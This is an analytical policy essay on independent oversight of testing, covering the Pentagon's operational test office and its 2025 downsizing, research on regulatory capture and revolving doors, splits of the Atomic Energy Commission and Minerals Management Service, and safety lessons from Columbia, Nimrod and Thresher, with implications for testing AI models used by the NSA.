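The office's own counts show that realistic testing finds many faults. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* covers 75 operational tests in the 2015 fiscal year. In 48 of them, problems were serious enough to hurt the director's evaluation of the weapon, and 29 revealed serious problems that nobody had known about. But the services ran these tests and might have found the same faults without the office's oversight. Most of the serious problems were known beforehand, and many programmes had gone into testing with plans to fix them later.

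GAO's 13 cases are better evidence on independence, because the auditors compared what each service proposed with what the office made it do. The office got more testing in eight cases, more realistic testing in nine and follow-up tests in six. The services consistently wanted less testing and were willing to accept more risk. GAO chose the cases to cover a variety of weapons rather than at random, so these figures aren't reliable rates for weapons in general.

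The office can also change how people read results. DOT&E's *FY 2014 Annual Report* describes a test of a targeting system meant to help Navy helicopters attack small, fast boats. When analysts averaged all the results, the system seemed to meet its requirements. A more careful analysis, which the director says would not have happened without his office, showed that the system failed badly under one set of conditions. This is the office's account of its own success, but the mistake is common, and an average can hide a failure even from testers who are trying to be fair.

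Staff at the services' test agencies told GAO that they found it easier to take positions unpopular with weapon developers when the office backed them. This backing may have helped the services' own testers to be frank. If so, the count of five conflicting verdicts in 13 cases underestimates the office's effect, because it captures only disagreements.

The most systematic count of disputes comes from GAO's 2015 review. Military officials identified significant disputes with the testing office in 42 of the 454 programmes it oversaw between 2010 and 2014, or about 9%. The office approved 620 test plans in that period and rejected 14. GAO examined ten of the worst disputes and found that the office had valid concerns in all of them. Most ended, or looked likely to end, in the office's favour.

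That record is impressive, especially since the services picked the 42 disputes and had an incentive to include cases where the office was being unreasonable. However, resolving a valid concern isn't always worth the cost. GAO also didn't look for faults that both the service and the office had missed, so its review can't show how often the office was too lenient.

### The case against the office

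Military officials have complained about the office for decades. They told GAO that it asked for more testing than they needed or could afford, took too long to approve plans, and sometimes rejected plans that its own junior staff had agreed to. The weapon programmes pay for most operational testing, so the office can demand a test without paying for it.

Operational testing usually adds little to a programme's cost. The office's 2011 assessment of 78 programmes put the addition at about 1% of a programme's total cost. But two of the ten disputes GAO examined involved hundreds of millions of dollars. In one, the office wanted the Navy to test a new destroyer's defences by firing missiles at an uncrewed ship, since safety rules prevent realistic attacks on a ship with people aboard. Preliminary estimates put the extra cost at $320 million to $470 million, though the office thought the Navy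 could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment. The other dispute, over whether test ranges could imitate current air defences, led the Pentagon to spend about $491 million on equipment for testing the F-35 fighter and other systems.

Testing itself seems to cause few long delays. The 2014 annual report examined 115 programmes that had run at least six months late. Problems in conducting tests contributed to 26 of the delays and were never the only cause, while faults that testing revealed contributed to 87. According to ExecutiveGov, a 2011 review commissioned by the Pentagon's acquisition chief found that testing contributed to delays in seven of 40 late programmes and was the main cause in none.

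The 2014 figures come from the office under criticism. The study defined problems in conducting tests as trouble with resources, instruments or execution, which doesn't obviously cover one of the main complaints, the months spent waiting for the office to approve a plan.

Delay can also hurt the soldiers whom testing is meant to protect. The Marine Corps wanted the Enhanced Combat Helmet to meet an urgent need, but the programme fell about 12 months behind during testing and cost about $2 million more than planned. Marine officials partly blamed a new test policy that the office had issued shortly before the first test. The office mostly blamed the manufacturer and the Marines' own extra tests. Meanwhile, Marines had to keep wearing an older helmet that the Corps considered worse. Less testing might have replaced it sooner, but might also have missed a defect in the new helmet. A manufacturing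 change had weakened the new helmet, which failed a test with small-arms fire in 2012 before the maker fixed it.

The complaint that the office duplicates the services' own tests is weaker. The services do run their own tests, and a former senior official said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that a smaller office was therefore unlikely to make equipment less safe. But the office mostly reviews plans and data that the services produce, so it duplicates their work only as much as an audit duplicates bookkeeping. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief, was more moderate in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025), calling the office valuable but "burdensome" and saying its scope had grown enough that cutting it back might make some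 sense.

### The cut of 2025

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It gave officials a week to stop using outside contractors. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also put Carroll Quade, until then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge of the office, which checks the Navy's tests.

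Accounts of the cut give very different numbers, mainly because they count different things.

| Source of the count | Before | After | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense One | 94 | 45 | Employees before; civilians and military staff after |
| Breaking Defense | 126 | 30 | Authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled |
| GAO | 89 | 30, then 45 | Authorised civilian posts, listed by unit |
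| GAO | 265 | 173 | All programmes on the oversight list |
| POGO | 251 | 152 | Programmes listed for operational testing |

*Staff and programmes at the Pentagon test office around the 2025 reorganisation.*

The figure of 126 comes from GAO's briefing slides, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The posts in GAO's list of units add up to 89, and the other 37 may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished. Hegseth's memorandum allowed 45 people, including military staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 46 because it counts the one senior executive separately from the 30 civilians. By January 2026 the office had regained some of its lost civilian posts and, by coincidence, had 45 of them, not counting military staff.

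The two programme counts differ because the full list also includes weapons that the office oversees only for live-fire testing. GAO's yearly figures show that 173 programmes remained after the office removed about 90, although Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the removal.

Some removals were routine because the programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. In other cases the office decided it no longer needed to oversee the programme. For example, it stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new XM7 rifle, although it had found in its annual report that the rifle with its electronic sight would probably suffer a critical failure during a 72-hour mission.

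### Independent but short of experts

The law that makes the office independent of the services stayed in force throughout, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the office had less capacity to do its job. Its action officers, who each follow particular weapons, said they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Some had more work than they could handle. The officers also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that stores the data.

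Military Times (2026) reports from GAO's slides that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming radars and radios. It was also overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers feared that the services could choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests, and an independent tester has little power if the organisation it checks can decide which systems it sees.

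GAO identified a risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented faults, but no case where this has happened. Such a case would take time to appear, and a weaker test office would be less likely to find it.

In 2025 the office very quickly lost many of its specialists and contractors, at a time when weapons depended far more on software than they had in 1997. Someone who knows ships will make larger errors when judging radar jammers, and those errors can cancel out the benefit of being neutral. Headcount alone doesn't explain the problem. When GAO praised the office's work in 1997, it had 41 authorised staff for 219 programmes, or about five programmes per post. By early 2026 it had 45 civilian posts for 173 programmes, or fewer than four per post.

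Congress had protected the office from the services, but the cut also showed that the defence secretary still controlled its staff and could shrink it in a week. Congress responded in the defence act for 2026 by requiring him to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) wrote on behalf of several members of Congress that the Pentagon wasn't meeting that requirement, and that all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Most of what outsiders know about the testing office's record comes from those reports and from GAO.

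Hegseth has a serious argument for accepting some of this risk. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops have to fight with old weapons while they wait for new ones, and GAO found in 2025 that major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. But if testing rarely causes long delays, weakening the test office will not save much of that time.

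### What soldiers should be asked

GAO wants users to have more influence over testing, though in a different role from the one the services already have. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) recommends that test plans include agreements with the troops who will use a weapon about how testers will get their feedback throughout development. Leading companies do this with their customers, but the Pentagon's policies for its largest programmes and for the fast-track route mostly didn't require it. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 testing recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren's letter, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

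This advice fits well with an independent test office because it brings in soldiers' knowledge without asking them to approve the weapon. Users may even want the outside check. After the Army failed several times to deploy an upgraded system for matching fingerprints and other biometric data, two military commands asked the test office to oversee the system's testing. The Army's programme officials later told GAO that the office had helped them get the system tested and deployed on time.

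In 2014 the office told testers not to ask operators how accurate or fast a system was, since instruments measure that better. Surveys should cover what operators know from using the system, such as how hard it is to work with. A hospital could apply the same rule to its sepsis alert by asking nurses how the alert disrupts their work and using patient records to count the cases it misses.

### Testing weapons that use AI

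The office has so far said more about how it plans to test AI than about what it has found. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Quade lists AI and autonomy among the technologies that testing must keep up with. He wants test ranges that can imitate enemy systems using AI, and better measurements of the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who operate AI-enabled equipment. The introduction gives no results from tests of AI systems. The 2025 reorganisation abolished the directorate responsible for emerging technologies, although the office has since rebuilt much of its cyber staff.

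Quade also plans to combine contractor, developmental and operational testing much more closely, and to use data from systems already in service. This makes sense for AI, because a developer may update a model several times before a traditional test programme has finished testing the first version. The danger is that more of the evidence will come from tests that the office didn't design. GAO warned in 1997 that replacing operational tests with other sources of data would limit the office's oversight, because the office didn't control how others produced that data.

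The office could in principle do for the NSA's AI models what it does for tanks. It has some experience with the agency, since its 2015 figures on faults found in testing included NSA programmes. But it would need to hire people who understand AI models. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's former acquisition chief, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that experts in testing complex weapons are already people "you can't just grab off the street".

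## What do studies of regulatory capture show?

Congress created the Pentagon test office because it doubted that the armed services would judge their own weapons strictly. Most research on lenient public bodies is about a different danger, regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers the rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. People often allege capture but seldom prove it. The idea also doesn't apply well to an agency like the NSA, which wants to use the product itself.

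### Stigler's argument

The best-known theory of why regulation favors industries comes from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the government designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists at the time assumed instead that governments regulate to protect the public, and that rules which hurt the public are either mistakes or side effects of pursuing some other goal.

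George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) begins with what an industry wants from the state. The state can coerce people, which no company can lawfully do. An industry could ask for cash, but new firms would then enter the business to share the subsidy, so a rule that keeps them out is often worth more. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had by then not let any new major carrier start up since its creation in 1938. Industries may also want the state to fix prices or suppress rival products, as butter producers wanted it to do with margarine.

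Stigler then explains why a democracy would agree. He put the cost of US quotas on imported oil at $5 billion a year or more, or about $25 per American. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, let alone change their vote over it. The oil companies gained enough from the quotas to pay for campaigns and party workers, and to back opponents of politicians who refused them. A politician who turns down ten large industries makes ten determined enemies and gets little thanks from the public.

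Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so railroads had the most to gain from strict limits in states where the average rail haul was short. Limits were stricter in those states, and looser where farmers owned more trucks and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. But the result for roads fits the public-interest view just as well, because heavy trucks damage poor roads. In Stigler's other test, of when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

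This is weak evidence for a claim about regulation in general. Even an anniversary essay in ProMarket, the online magazine of a Chicago research centre named after Stigler, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

His practical advice has held up better. He thought criticising the railroad regulator for favouring railroads was as pointless as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. To get different decisions, reformers would have to reward commissioners for something other than their services to the railroads. By the same logic, telling officials at a spy agency to be neutral about their own tools will probably do less than changing how rejecting a tool affects their careers.

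### Capture without a bargain

In Stigler's account, regulators and politicians trade favours for votes and money. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe several ways an industry can get what it wants without such a trade. A company can threaten a regulator with lawsuits or political trouble. It can also seek weaker rules rather than rules that keep out competitors, and Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture. Most recent accusations are of this kind, which is also the most relevant here because a user who wants a tool approved usually wants a lower standard.

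Regulators may also depend on the industry for information. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission often lacked the first-hand information it needed to enforce its rules, and relied heavily on the industry's own records. Such reliance can distort a regulator's view even when nobody lies. Analysts who reviewed the plants' incident reports focused on broken equipment and paid little attention to serious operator errors, errors of a kind that turned out to matter a great deal at Three Mile Island.

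Regulators can also come to share the industry's outlook, a process the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. An essay in ProMarket gives the example of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They deal with defence lawyers throughout an investigation and often move to defence firms later, but they rarely have contact with the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of investors. The essay suggests they may absorb the defence side's hostility to private lawsuits without noticing.

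### What would prove it?

Carpenter and Moss set a demanding test for anyone who claims that capture has happened. They must first define the public interest precisely enough that the definition could be proved wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

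Many accusations of regulatory capture offer only a motive or a list of winners as evidence. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. In 1992 another economist, Kip Viscusi, noticed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He inferred that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also survive because American laws are hard to change, or because the public likes them.

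Scholars have also relied heavily on an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became US attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new railroad commission, because as it aged it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected the commission to do. Carpenter and Moss think the case against the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to passing their test, but even there they find it hard to prove that the airlines caused the policy.

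The first part of the test can be as hard as the last. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the laws that Congress has passed as one measure of the public interest. That would help little with the NSA's AI tests, because the June order and NSPM-11 came from the president, not Congress. NSPM-11 also demands both speed and reliability, so an agency could claim to be following it whether it quickly approved an unreliable model or held the model back.

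Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases of capture. The test is sensible for a historian or journalist who is about to accuse someone, but it is too strict for deciding who should judge in future. A judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear its case, even if nobody has proved that the shares changed an earlier ruling.

They also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rules or replace the whole system. They expect weak capture to be fairly common. If they're right, evidence that a user body is biased is a reason to check its decisions, but only sometimes a reason to take away its power to make them.

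### The patent examiners

Researchers can look for capture by following officials who later take jobs with the people they used to regulate. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) does this for examiners at the US patent office, using just over a million applications that the office decided between 2001 and 2015.

Most inventors hire a law firm to write and file their patent applications. The patent office sends each application to a small group of examiners who specialise in the technology, then assigns it to one of them more or less at random, so an examiner can't favour a law firm by picking out its best applications. Supervisors have little time to check junior examiners' work. Many examiners leave after a few years for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file patents.

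Patent examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent when the law firm that filed the application later hired them. The average grant rate was 63%. The 8.5-point estimate allows for some examiners granting more patents to all firms and some firms filing better applications.

One innocent explanation is that examiners may come to admire the firms that send them good work and then apply for jobs there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this and found that examiners were also about 5 points more likely to grant patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might have hoped to work. Examiners favoured the firms that later hired them by an average of 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely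 to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern, so loyalty to a home region probably doesn't explain it.

The favoured patents were also broader. During examination, an applicant typically adds about 65 words of qualifications to the patent's shortest main claim, which narrows what the patent covers. Applicants added 12 to 14 fewer words when their law firm later hired the examiner. Later patents cited the favoured ones 21–27% less often, which suggests the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

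This is strong evidence of bias, but it doesn't pass Carpenter and Moss's test, because the data don't show that the law firms did anything to cause the bias. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that no explicit deal is necessary, since an examiner may avoid annoying a firm they will soon ask for a job. If a firm can benefit this much without doing anything, a test that requires intent will miss some of the bias that matters most.

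### The securities lawyers

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, looked for the same problem among SEC trial lawyers and mostly found the opposite. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 100 of these lawyers later joined private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC.

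The study measured toughness in three ways: how much money the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. In cases with a financial penalty, lawyers who later joined law firms won more money than their colleagues. The two groups did not differ overall on the other two measures.

The lawyers who joined firms with many SEC cases were the toughest, even though they had the most to gain from pleasing the defence side. Compared with joining a firm at the median for SEC work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

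However, enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who later joined these specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined employed many former SEC staff. Contacts may be worth more in those jobs.

The study also covers only cases the SEC had already decided to bring. A lawyer could favour a future employer earlier and more quietly by letting an investigation drop. Michael Smallberg of POGO told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. deHaan and colleagues checked cases with heavy press coverage, which the SEC would have found hard to drop, and saw no extra leniency there. That result is only indirect evidence, because the SEC doesn't release data on people it investigated but never charged. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still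 considered the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

### Why the same career can reward leniency or skill

The effect of a revolving door depends partly on why employers hire former officials. Employers who want connections at the agency give officials a reason to make friends there, while employers who want expertise give them a reason to master the rules and show that mastery in difficult cases.

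Patent examiners and SEC prosecutors also differ in who gains from their leniency. A patent lawyer wants the patent, so an examiner who refuses it disappoints a potential employer. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC has less reason to resent a tough prosecutor. It loses some cases, but its clients have more reason to pay for a good defence when they fear the SEC. Prosecutors also demonstrate skill by winning in public, while examiners can demonstrate it and still grant the patent. Writing for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann compare such an examiner to an academic reviewer who makes sophisticated criticisms of a paper and then recommends it anyway.

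The two findings may be more compatible than they look. The patents that departing examiners granted were cited 6–9% more often than those their colleagues granted, except for patents granted to future and prospective employers. So these examiners may have been good judges of patents in general but biased towards those employers, much as Li's grant reviewers were well informed about their own areas and biased towards them. SEC lawyers could likewise be tough on average but gentle with a few defendants, which deHaan and colleagues say their averages can't rule out.

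Neither study argues for banning such moves. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban could discourage talented people from becoming examiners. This problem would be acute for an AI testing body, because the developers it tests are also the obvious employers for its staff.

### When no outside firm does the capturing

Carpenter and Moss define capture by the intent and action of the regulated industry, though they allow that other groups, such as labour unions, could also capture an agency. In both cases, the influence comes from outside the agency. When an agency is lenient about a tool because it needs the tool for its own work, there may be no outside influence, so "mission bias" is a better term than "capture".

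Much of the theory still applies. Stigler's point about concentrated gains and scattered costs describes the British face-matching dispute quite well, with police forces in place of the oil companies. The first two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test also work for a user body, because an investigator can still ask what the right standard would be and whether the agency moved away from it. The third part, which concerns a company's lobbying, needs changing. The investigator would instead have to examine what the agency's leaders wanted and whether they overruled their testers to get it.

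The remedies also differ. Rules against gifts, shares and job offers do little about an official who sincerely believes in the mission. Governments have sometimes tried the more drastic remedy of taking the mission away from the regulator.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already worked on nuclear weapons, to promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. In a history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work, describes these functions as in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". The AEC gave most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion.

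By the late 1960s, companies were ordering reactors much larger than any in operation, and the AEC's experts worried that a melting core could break through the building meant to contain it. Safety therefore depended on emergency systems that would flood the core with water. According to the NRC's own account, the AEC diverted money from safety research on existing reactor types to the fast breeder reactor, a new design its leaders badly wanted.

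In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the test didn't prove that real systems would fail. But the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. Utilities were pressing the commission for faster licences, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

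The utilities' pressure on the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) looks like ordinary capture, but the breeder reactor was the AEC's own project. The industry's influence is hard to separate from the agency's own aims, since the AEC and the industry wanted much the same thing.

The AEC did act on safety. After the tests, it set limits on reactor heat that would force some plants to run at lower power. In 1971 it also proposed cutting the permitted radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. But it had hidden bad news to protect a programme, and after that many people didn't believe its reassurances, even those that most radiation experts thought were right. An agency that promotes the technology it judges can therefore lose the public's trust even when its judgement is sound.

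*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission to 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency took over energy research and development. The people who licensed reactors no longer had a breeder programme of their own to protect.

The accident at Three Mile Island came four years later. The president's commission found that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" survived at the NRC, including among key officials just below the top. The NRC required applicants to analyse accidents in which one system failed, but not accidents in which two failed independently, as happened at Three Mile Island. It had no systematic way to learn from problems at other plants and was slow to apply new safety standards to old reactors. The commission recommended putting the agency under a single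 administrator from outside, who could bring in new people.

Some of these faults had little to do with promotion, since a wholly independent agency can also fail to read its incident reports. But the attitudes persisted after the legal duty to promote had ended. Setting up a new AI tester by transferring staff from the NSA carries a similar risk, because those staff would bring the expertise it needs but probably also some of the NSA's outlook.

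A split also doesn't end the argument over how strict the regulator should be. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, up to a 2024 law and a Trump executive order. The researchers find that the latest reforms are making the agency more efficient, but warn that badly targeted changes could undermine public confidence.

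### Splitting the Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules on the rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. A columnist in the *Wall Street Journal* called the agency a "rubber stamp for BP" and a striking example of capture. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible in this case, but they cite Christopher Carrigan's chapter on the spill as part of the work suggesting that people diagnose capture too often. An agency that earns revenue for the government from drilling has a reason to favour drilling even without pressure from oil companies.

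The Interior Department split the agency into separate offices for leasing, revenue and safety. The safety office, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, was set up in 2011 and performed poorly in its first years. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that it still investigated incidents using policies and procedures that predated the spill. In 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of high-risk government programmes.

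A GAO official told Congress that the bureau's leaders had relied on outside consultants to design a new inspection scheme and had not made good use of regional staff with long experience of similar inspections. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*, he thought the bureau would have got the scheme right the first time if it had relied more on its field staff.

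The bureau's management did improve. A later GAO review, described in 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, found that the bureau had met all the criteria for the restructuring after a programme of more than 180 actions. But this didn't make it a strong enforcer everywhere. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, which examined how the bureau makes companies remove old wells and platforms, found that its citations were essentially warnings and that fines were rare and could take years.

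After the split, the people inspecting rigs no longer sold the leases, though both groups still answered to the same Interior secretary. The split couldn't create better procedures, which the bureau took years to develop, or a willingness to punish. Neither this split nor the AEC's has a good comparison, because nobody can observe how the undivided agency would have performed after the same scandal.

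### Could anyone prove capture in AI testing?

The US government's AI framework shows how secrecy can make an accusation of capture impossible to prove or disprove. If the government published the draft that companies saw, the companies' edits and the final text, outsiders could see which provisions changed and who asked for the changes. That would supply much of the evidence needed to meet the second and third parts of Carpenter and Moss's test.

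Who benefits from the framework isn't enough to show whether it is a case of capture. The framework reportedly burdens the leading companies and spares their smaller rivals, while Stigler would have expected the leaders to seek the reverse. Perhaps the leaders had little influence, or perhaps they wanted a mild scheme to head off a strict one. The NSA may gain early access to models, but that doesn't show that it shaped the framework to get that access.

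Outsiders also can't check whether the Commerce Department's testing centre is softening its findings to suit the industry, because they have no recent published findings to compare with the older ones.

Secrecy may also affect how testers behave. If SEC lawyers are tough partly because winning in public advertises their skill, AI testers who publish their results have a similar incentive. Testers whose work stays classified are more like patent examiners than SEC lawyers, because they can impress only their colleagues and the developers who see their assessments, and those developers may be their next employers.

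## When have operators kept their own systems safe?

An agency that wants to use a tool can still judge its safety well. The US Navy certifies the safety of its own submarines, American nuclear companies inspect each other's plants, and both have good records. NASA and Britain's Ministry of Defence also judged the safety of craft they operated, and each lost a crew to a hazard that staff had seen signs of for more than 20 years. All four employed safety staff. The main difference was whether they could overrule the people responsible for schedules and budgets.

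### The shuttle programme and its waivers

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home 16 days later, killing seven astronauts. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

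The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget and the technical requirements, which it could waive. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Waivers covered 3,233 of these, or about 77%, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA granted a waiver whenever it couldn't redesign or replace a part, so a waiver wasn't necessarily reckless. But the people granting waivers would miss their own launch dates if they refused.

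Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years. Because those shuttles had all come home, managers came to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. Two missions before Columbia's last, foam hit a booster rocket, and the programme went ahead with the next flight. The manager who chaired Columbia's mission team later admitted in an email that the reasoning for this was "lousy".

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. They relied partly on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for.

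NASA's safety staff said very little during all this. The shuttle programme funded them and decided how much safety work to buy. One official both advised the programme on safety and ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was responsible for independently assessing his own work.

NASA had heard these criticisms before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. GAO objected to this in 1990. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for a launch, so that it could stop any flight.

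The Columbia board recommended a separate engineering authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would get its funding directly from headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

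NASA put the new authority in its chief engineer's office. According to SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed the changes thought this arrangement met the board's intent. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011, but that doesn't show the reform worked. At the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights without changing anything.

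### The Nimrod fire

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod, an ageing reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people aboard. An RAF inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, then spent two years investigating the wider causes for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

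In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes a safety system once led by a powerful figure, the RAF's chief engineer. In the 1990s, the chief engineer answered for the airworthiness of every fleet. He and his deputy had a permanent audit team, and he personally questioned the officers in charge of each type of aircraft. One former official recalled that "you would get skinned alive" if you didn't know exactly what was happening to your fleet.

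The ministry abolished the post in 2000, when its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years. Most of the work fell to project teams, each under one officer who managed an aircraft's budget, contracts and support. The Nimrod team's leader was also its project engineer, so he had to deliver on time and within budget while insisting on safety when it conflicted with either. His official letter of responsibilities had 31 paragraphs, and airworthiness came last. The senior officer who delegated responsibility for airworthiness to him oversaw about 25 teams, and until 2005 none of his line managers was an engineer.

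In 1998 an RAF review team warned the ministry that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and a smaller share of working aircraft. Officials dismissed the concerns as "crew-room level" comment. This kind of domain expertise should make users good judges of safety, but the ministry ignored it because it came from people too low in the ranks.

Hiring outsiders didn't help much. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the project team wrote a "safety case", a document meant to show with evidence that the Nimrod was safe. QinetiQ, another company, was the independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. According to the review's summary, the project team had not involved the aircraft's operators enough or read BAE's reports carefully.

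Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted 80. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he argued for independence in setting safety policy, regulating, auditing and enforcing. The Military Aviation Authority, which opened on 1 April 2010, does much of this. It writes the rules for all three services and audits whether they comply. Engineers can contact it without going through their commanders, and the services must name the individuals personally responsible for risks to life.

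The armed services, rather than the new authority, kept the job of releasing an aircraft type to service, so the users still decide, though under somebody else's rules. Haddon-Cave also wanted the authority's money and staff ring-fenced, which the government accepted only in principle. An outside audit in 2012, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, found that the authority had never been fully staffed.

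### Submarines after the Thresher

The US Navy lost the submarine Thresher on 10 April 1963, with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that one or more brazed pipe joints probably burst, and the spray shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Ice then seems to have blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine up. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. A shipyard had recently inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method and found 14% below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were bad. The yard did these inspections only where they wouldn't delay the ship.

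Within two months the Navy had started its submarine safety programme, known as SUBSAFE. It aims only to keep water out of the submarine and make sure it can recover from a flood. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

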